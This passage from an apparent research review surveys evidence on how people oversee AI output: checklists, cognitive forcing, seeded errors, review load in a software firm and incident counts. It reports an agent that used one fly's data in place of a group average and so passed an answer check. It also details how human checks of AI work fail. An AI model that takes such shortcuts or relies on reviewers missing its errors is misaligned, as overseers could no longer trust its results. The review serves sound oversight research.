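A checklist of an AI system's known faults could have the same weakness. Suppose a benefits office tells reviewers to look for wrong dates, mixed-up names and missing income, but the AI misreads a regulation. A reviewer who checks all three items may spend longer on the case, feel surer about it and still miss the error. This extrapolates from students making diagnoses, but it is a good reason to seed some errors that the checklist doesn't mention along with those it does.

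The experiment gives little support to general advice such as "consider alternatives". The prompt to write and rank diagnoses raised accuracy by an estimated four points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 14. Kämmer and colleagues note that earlier research had also not shown that general checklists substantially reduce errors.

Checklists can also change which kind of mistake people make. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, Cwik, Papen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned psychotherapists in Germany to diagnose three written cases with or without checklists, and analysed the answers of the 475 who finished. Therapists in the checklist group first picked a diagnosis, which opened a list of its official criteria. They marked whether the case described each symptom, decided whether the case met the criteria, and could then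 switch to another diagnosis. A reviewer who forms a provisional view and then tests it item by item would work in much the same way.

The checklists reduced false diagnoses. Without a checklist, the odds of adding a false second diagnosis, instead of giving only the correct one, were 2.6 to 5.3 times as high, depending on the case. For the patients with generalised anxiety disorder and borderline personality disorder, the odds of giving a wrong diagnosis were about five times as high without a checklist.

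But the checklists also led therapists to miss severe depression. The odds of finding no disorder in that case, instead of diagnosing it correctly, were about 20 times as high with a checklist as without one. Yet the therapists with checklists were more confident in their diagnoses. The case description included everything needed for the diagnosis but contained no information about suicidal behaviour, which is one of the criteria. Therapists who went through the list may have missed the diagnosis because they gave too much weight to the symptom they couldn't tick.

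In signal detection terms, these therapists seem to have wanted more evidence before diagnosing depression. A checklist could have the same effect on reviewers if it required them to establish several points before rejecting an AI output. They would reject fewer sound outputs but might let more faulty ones through.

Of the 834 people who responded, 357 did not finish the survey, and the two groups that remained differed in age and experience. Cwik and colleagues weighted the results to correct for this, but weighting can correct only for differences they measured.

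### A checklist that AI fills in

Reviewers may also receive a checklist that an AI system has already completed, which gives them one more AI output to judge. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The study used language models to turn past reviews into 100 questions that a reader could answer from a paper alone, such as whether it compares its method with suitable alternatives.

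In the human part of the study, 20 people each ranked two sets of three papers, one with the checklist filled in by the language model Grok 4.5 and one without a checklist. The researchers checked whether each pair of papers was in the same order as the conference reviewers' average ratings. Participants put 48% of pairs (about 29 of 60) in the wrong order without the checklist, which is about as bad as guessing, and 22% (about 13 of 60) with it.

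The improvement is large but imprecisely estimated. Liu and colleagues give no confidence interval or significance test for it. If the 60 pairs in each condition were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about 10 to 42 percentage points. However, the pairs were not independent, because each ranking produced three of them and the whole study used only six papers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from having a checklist. Participants read an AI's answers to the questions instead of working through them themselves, so a group that received the AI's findings as an ordinary review might have done just as well. The study measured success by agreement with NeurIPS reviewers and took its questions from NeurIPS reviews of other papers, so participants may have learned from the checklist what those reviewers tend to value. The study did not test the most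 important question for supervision, which is whether participants noticed when the AI had filled in an item wrongly.

The paper's other main results come from a simulation in which language models played all the reviewers. Its measure of error has two parts:

Error = (variation between individual reviewers ÷ number of reviewers) + bias²

Bias is how far the checklist shifts the average score from what a large group of reviewers would give without it. Adding reviewers averages out their individual differences, but it can't remove a shift they all share.

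With three simulated reviewers, the checklist reduced error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and by 21% on papers from ICLR, another machine learning conference. The benefit shrank with more reviewers, and committees without the checklist caught up at about ten reviewers for NeurIPS and five for ICLR. The set-up favoured the checklist to some extent, because each simulated reviewer without it could consider only one narrow group of issues, while those with it could consider the full list. Liu and colleagues added this restriction to imitate real reviewers' limited coverage, but the size of the benefit depends on how realistic it is.

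Real peer review provides an example of why shared mistakes are dangerous. Liu and colleagues examined the notes of NeurIPS area chairs, who weigh up the reviews of each paper. The notes included 5.7% of the issues that one reviewer had raised and 56.5% of those that three or more had raised. Whether an issue was correct made no difference to whether the notes included it, although a language model judged correctness. If an AI fills in one item of a shared checklist wrongly and three reviewers repeat it, the person overseeing them may take the error for a consensus.

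### Prompts to working reviewers

Most of these experiments took place outside people's normal work. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ICLR 2025 ran during actual peer review. After reviewers submitted their reviews, an AI tool flagged vague or unprofessional comments and emailed suggestions, which reviewers could ignore. For example, it asked a reviewer who thought a paper might not suit the conference to explain why.

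The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 43% of them received suggestions. Reviewers revised about a quarter of reviews, which became clearer and more informative, and authors and reviewers engaged more. An optional prompt can therefore change what many busy people do. But the tool was meant to help reviewers express their criticisms better, and a clearer criticism can still be wrong. The reported results do not show whether reviewers found more of the papers' faults.

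*Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022) reports a code review experiment that separates the effect of a checklist from the effect of telling reviewers what to look for. In it, 150 people, most of them experienced developers, reviewed code that contained a security vulnerability. Participants told to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find it as those who were not. Giving them a security checklist as well did not significantly improve detection, even when the checklist was tailored to the code.

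If Braz and colleagues had compared the checklist group only with people who had no instructions, the checklist would have looked very effective. A trial of a checklist for AI supervision therefore also needs a group that gets a one-line instruction, such as "check the figures against the filing". If that group catches as many errors as the checklist group, the organisation can use the shorter instruction instead.

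### Cognitive forcing

Software can enforce cognitive forcing by withholding the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an answer, so reviewers cannot tick the box without doing the step.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right about the ingredient for three-quarters of the meals. In the first form, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups either saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation and in some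 cases a confidence score, or had no AI.

| Outcome | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled correct choices when the AI was wrong. The effect on correct choices was 0.66 standard deviations, fairly large for an experiment of this kind, and the effect on overreliance was 0.36. The results were weaker for the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, participants got the full decision right 9% of the time with forcing and 3% without it, and the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly.

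When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people without AI, who picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. Across all meals, people with forcing did better than people without AI because the AI was usually right. The arrangement passes the comparison test if every wrong choice does the same harm, but it could fail if the AI's mistakes fell mainly on the most serious cases.

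Forcing may also make people reject good advice. It greatly improved choices when the AI was wrong but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so people must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient for about 67% of meals with forcing and 72% without it. These are rough estimates that Buçinca and colleagues don't report, and the gap may be due to chance.

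People also rated forcing as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They trusted and liked it slightly less, though these differences were not statistically significant. Across the study, people who gave a system lower ratings for trust and preference tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Staff ratings could therefore favour the less safe design, as with sycophantic chatbots.

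Buçinca and colleagues do not list decision time among their outcomes, but the delay could take up much of a shift. In the earlier example of 400 cases in eight hours, a 30-second wait per case would take up 200 minutes unless reviewers used it to examine the case. An organisation could reserve the delay for high-risk cases if it had a reliable way to identify them.

The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, participants who said they enjoy such work improved from 2% to 11% on the full decision. Those who enjoy it less improved from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved at picking the right ingredient, so the second group also responded to the forcing.

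### Questions about an AI's plan

Choosing an ingredient is much simpler than reviewing an agent's plan for a long task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-written plans and the drafts produced from them. 214 people reviewed the AI's work on five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so they contained the same errors.

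One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Participants then wrote feedback on the work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and the group that considered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore suggests that looking for assumptions works better than considering "what if" questions, but not that either exercise works better than none. The paper's abstract overstates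 this result by calling the assumptions exercise the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

A further analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, the assumptions group had significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45), despite having the highest unadjusted accuracy. The adjusted ranking of the four groups was exactly the reverse of the unadjusted one. The ranking of the tasks also reversed, so that faulty plans appeared easier to judge correctly than sound ones. An accidental coding error that counted inaccurate feedback as accurate would explain both reversals, but that is only a guess. The assumptions exercise helped significantly if the guess is right, but may have done harm if it is wrong.

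Even the control group faced some forcing, because everyone had to rate whether the AI's work was ready to use before the exercises began, and then rate it again. Pausing to judge the work may have made the control group more careful than people who just receive a plan and click "approve".

The exercises did not significantly increase participants' overall mental workload. People who did both exercises rated them as more demanding, but also more helpful, than did people who only looked for assumptions. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the "what if" questions, which one person said interrupted their thinking. These ratings are again weak evidence about error detection, since doing both exercises did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with doing neither.

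A language model had written the multiple-choice options for the assumptions exercise, so participants were relying partly on AI output to judge AI work. The researchers fixed these options in advance, but if an assistant wrote such questions for each new plan, it could leave out the mistaken assumption, and the reviewer would complete the exercise without considering it.

### How the trials compare

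| Trial | Design | Did behaviour change? | Did accuracy or results change? | Relevance to AI supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin and colleagues, radiography | 14 people, same images before and after, no control group | Three changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones | No significant change | Direct use of AI, but no AI errors |
| Haynes and colleagues, surgery | Eight hospitals, before and after | Teams took more of the safety steps | Fewer deaths and complications | Indirect; measured actions as well as results |
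| Urbach and colleagues, surgery | 101 hospitals, before and after | Not observed | No significant change | Indirect; adoption on paper may not change practice |
| Kämmer and colleagues, diagnosis | Randomised, 90 students | More time, no extra tests | Better only when the list contained the answer | Indirect; lists may miss new kinds of error |
| Cwik and colleagues, diagnosis | Randomised, 475 therapists analysed | Fewer false diagnoses given | Mixed: more missed depression | Indirect; a list can raise the threshold for flagging |
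| Liu and colleagues, peer review | 20 people, with and without an AI-completed list | Rankings moved towards the conference's | Ranking error fell from 0.48 to 0.22, no significance test | Close, but no test of wrong AI answers |
| ICLR 2025, as described by Chen and colleagues | Randomised, over 20,000 reviews | About a quarter of reviews revised | Clearer reviews; error detection not reported | Real work, but about how reviewers write |
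| Braz and colleagues, code review | Experiment with 150 people | More attention to security, judging by detection | The instruction helped; the checklist added nothing significant | Close to checking AI-written code |
| Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing | Randomised, 199 people | Less overreliance on the wrong ingredient | Better when the AI was wrong, unchanged overall | Direct, but a simple task with novices |
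| Ghosh and colleagues, cognitive forcing | Controlled experiment, 214 people | No significant fall in overreliance against the control group | Unclear; the analyses conflict | Direct, with realistic AI plans |

None of these trials tests an organisational checklist. The Ontario study comes closest because whole hospitals adopted the surgical checklist, but teams used it for individual patients. Testing the EDPS checklist or the template by Gaube and colleagues would require a trial in which some organisations complete the document and others do not.

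For example, a benefits agency with 40 offices could randomly choose 20 to complete the EDPS checklist and fix the gaps they find. Six months later, it could plant the same errors in the AI's work at all 40 offices and compare detection rates. The agency would have to compare offices rather than individual reviewers, because reviewers in the same office share managers, training and workload limits. It should also record what each office changed after completing the checklist. If detection rates were the same in both groups, that record would help show whether the changes had failed or the offices had only filled in the form.

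## Surveys, field studies and incident records

The trials tested reviewers under conditions that researchers chose. Surveys, field studies and incident records cover ordinary work, where there are seldom known correct answers to check reviewers' decisions against, so they rarely show how many errors reviewers miss.

### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, September 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so few reviewers would learn anything new from training that only tells them this.

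The researchers also asked an open question about whether, why and how people check AI results. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check, and 24% said they rarely or never check. The 75% is 669 people, or 45% of the full sample.

Only 25% of the answers mentioned comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine, though some people may do this without mentioning it. Others described reading the output through and following up only if something seemed off, and 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for a suspicious result may skip verification when errors are hard to spot.

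One respondent wrote that company policy required checking every response, then described using another tool on "the responses that seem suspect". The employer could truthfully tick a checklist item on mandatory review even if the respondent checks only a few outputs.

People may also overstate how often they check AI output, because checking sounds responsible. The survey did not observe anyone checking or count the errors they found, whereas some of the experiments recorded whether people opened a source. It also covered the general public, many of whom use AI only for personal tasks. It is therefore weak evidence of how often professional reviewers verify AI work, and no evidence of what share of errors they catch.

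Respondents preferred reminders to double-check results over statements that AI can make mistakes, and some wanted instructions on how to check. Their preference doesn't show that such reminders work, but the request for instructions is reasonable, since official guidance on AI scribes often leaves them out too.

### Watching people oversee agents

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, uses observation as well as interviews. Its cases come from a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code can do ordinary research tasks acceptably. They give an agent a task, then examine its output and the record of its actions.

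Passi and Singh argue that users need four things to oversee a system effectively: adequate knowledge of what it can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. In the systems they observed, developers tended to provide ways to intervene, and sometimes to control the agent, but paid less attention to knowledge and observation.

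Their first case concerns auditing after the work is finished. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

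A reviewer who compared only the final number with an answer key would have approved this work, even though the same method could give a badly wrong answer with different flies. Organisations that use seeded errors should therefore put some in the method as well as in the result.

Reviewing the method can take a long time, though. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour.

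Live monitoring poses a different difficulty because the reviewer must notice a problem while the agent is still working. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent labels each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or moving through the air. To spot gross errors quickly, the lead researcher checks a graph to see whether the left and right legs alternate, as they should in a walking fly. But the programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible, so even an expert watching the right graph could miss the error.

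The third practice, steering, means setting instructions and limits before the agent starts. The scientists disagreed about how much to specify. A short prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions about the method, while a detailed one took more work and could give away so much of the solution that success proved little about the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

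These cases show how errors get past oversight, but not how often. They come from one laboratory, whose staff looked for failures as part of their job. A claims officer with 400 cases a day would have much less time to find an agent's shortcut. Passi and Singh can also describe only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

### Twice the output, less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the whole of a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

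The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is an increase by a factor of 1.46.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

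| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. These figures may mean that quality held up, because developers should have had to undo more changes if reviewers had let through many more faults. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author in the weeks after an AI-written change. Authors were busier after such changes, but they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer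 to get from first review to merging. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people would otherwise have had to find.

Review may instead have become shallower, with merge and revert rates too crude to show the consequences. Merge rates would also be high if reviewers approved changes without reading them, and a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall (1.8 times), although the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out hidden problems.

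The evidence that review became thinner is stronger than the evidence that quality rose or fell. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. Based on the percentages in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did more work, but the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers also had less time for each change. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If reviewers spent the same total time on twice as many changes of this size, their time per line would fall by about 70%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. A workload limit, which the EDPS checklist calls for, would have revealed this pressure if the company had set it low enough.

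The company's records can't provide a detection rate. The company could have measured one by planting the same faults in code that went through human review, AI review or both. It also had no limits on spending on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

Evidence from public code repositories is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

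By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people reviewing AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than people reviewing human-written code. These findings are compatible because the analysis leaves out code that nobody reviewed. People may review fewer AI-written changes but spend more effort on those they do review.

### When errors become rare

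Better AI could make reviewers check less. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which was written with the help of generative AI, summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why this could happen. Checking takes effort, and if the AI is nearly always right, most of that effort finds nothing. The pay needed to keep people checking therefore rises as the AI improves. An organisation might prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers engaged.

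Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, express the problem mathematically:

Share of correct final outputs = 1 − p × (1 − q)

Here p is the AI's error rate and q is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, which increases with effort. Suppose checking a case costs the reviewer £1 in effort and corrects 80% of errors, not checking corrects none, and the organisation pays a bonus for every correct output. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 16 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £6.25 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking raises the chance by only 0.8 points, so the bonus must be at least £125.

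Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary pay grows without limit under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the final outputs. Spot checks of ordinary cases don't solve the problem, because the AI is right in most of those too. They propose seeding errors and rewarding reviewers for catching them. If 5% of cases contain a seeded error, a reviewer who checks has a 4% chance per case of catching one. A £25 reward for each catch would then average £1 per case, which covers the £1 of effort spent checking, however rare the AI's own errors became.

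This is a theoretical result about people who weigh pay against effort. A nurse who checks a dose also cares about the patient, and few organisations pay reviewers a bonus for each correct case. The reward also works only if reviewers cannot tell which cases are seeded. There is some evidence that people do limit their effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, although they gave AI predictions too little weight overall.

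Even people who keep trying may miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

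At the 10% level, a majority vote of seven people missed more cancerous cells than a typical individual, because most individuals were wrong about half the time or more. So a second or third reviewer may add little protection if the rarity of errors affects them all the same way.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabeled images. The platform mixed these with images that had known answers and gave people feedback on the known ones. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabeled images when half of the feedback images showed such cells than when only 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

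An organisation could try the same with AI errors by giving reviewers regular practice on cases where faults are common. The reviewers would probably also raise more false alarms. But the study's participants were looking for unusual cells without an AI recommendation, so the method still needs to be tested on reviewers who are checking an AI's conclusions.

### What incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and failures involving AI. To estimate how often overreliance plays a part, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the title and description of each of 1,339 incidents to three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). All three models classified 147 of the incidents (11%) as involving overreliance, and only these were counted.

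One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. In the researcher's view, about 30% of the incidents that the models had counted as overreliance did not involve it. The validation figures also imply that about 17% of the incidents the models had rejected did involve overreliance. Applied to the whole database, these rates would give roughly 300 cases instead of 147.

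That estimate is rough. Only one person labelled the sample, and its description is inconsistent. According to the text, the models had counted half of the sampled incidents, but the results give 37%. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims. Their definition also included cases where nobody supervised the AI, so the count combines failed human review with missing human review, which call for different remedies.

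Better labels would not make the database more representative, because an incident enters it only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and makes it public. If a reviewer accepts a wrong benefits decision and the claimant never appeals, the error may go unreported. Organisations also have reasons to keep their failures private, and journalists are more likely to cover errors that are dramatic or easy to explain.

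The database also doesn't record how many times people used AI without incident. Reports of overreliance could double because reviewers became careless, because twice as many people used AI, or because the press took more interest. A fall in reports could mean that reviewers were catching more errors or that the public was noticing fewer. Incident records are useful for finding kinds of failure to test for, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

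### Six court cases that did not exist

Ibrahim and colleagues mention a 2023 incident in which lawyers submitted a court brief without realising that a language model had invented six of the cited cases. The lawyers were responsible for the brief and had full authority to change it, so the checklist items on authority would not have helped.

The EDPS item requiring every decision to be traceable to its grounds might not have caught the error either, because the brief cited a source for its claims and so appeared to comply. A second reviewer would have helped only if they had looked up the cases. Training based on the system's known failures might have helped if it covered invented citations, and a test that planted a false citation could have revealed in advance that the lawyers did not check citations.

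The most direct safeguard would have been a checklist step requiring the reviewer to find every cited case in a legal database and read the passage the brief relies on. Looking up the cases would have exposed all six. Reading the passages can catch a different error, where a real case does not support the argument.
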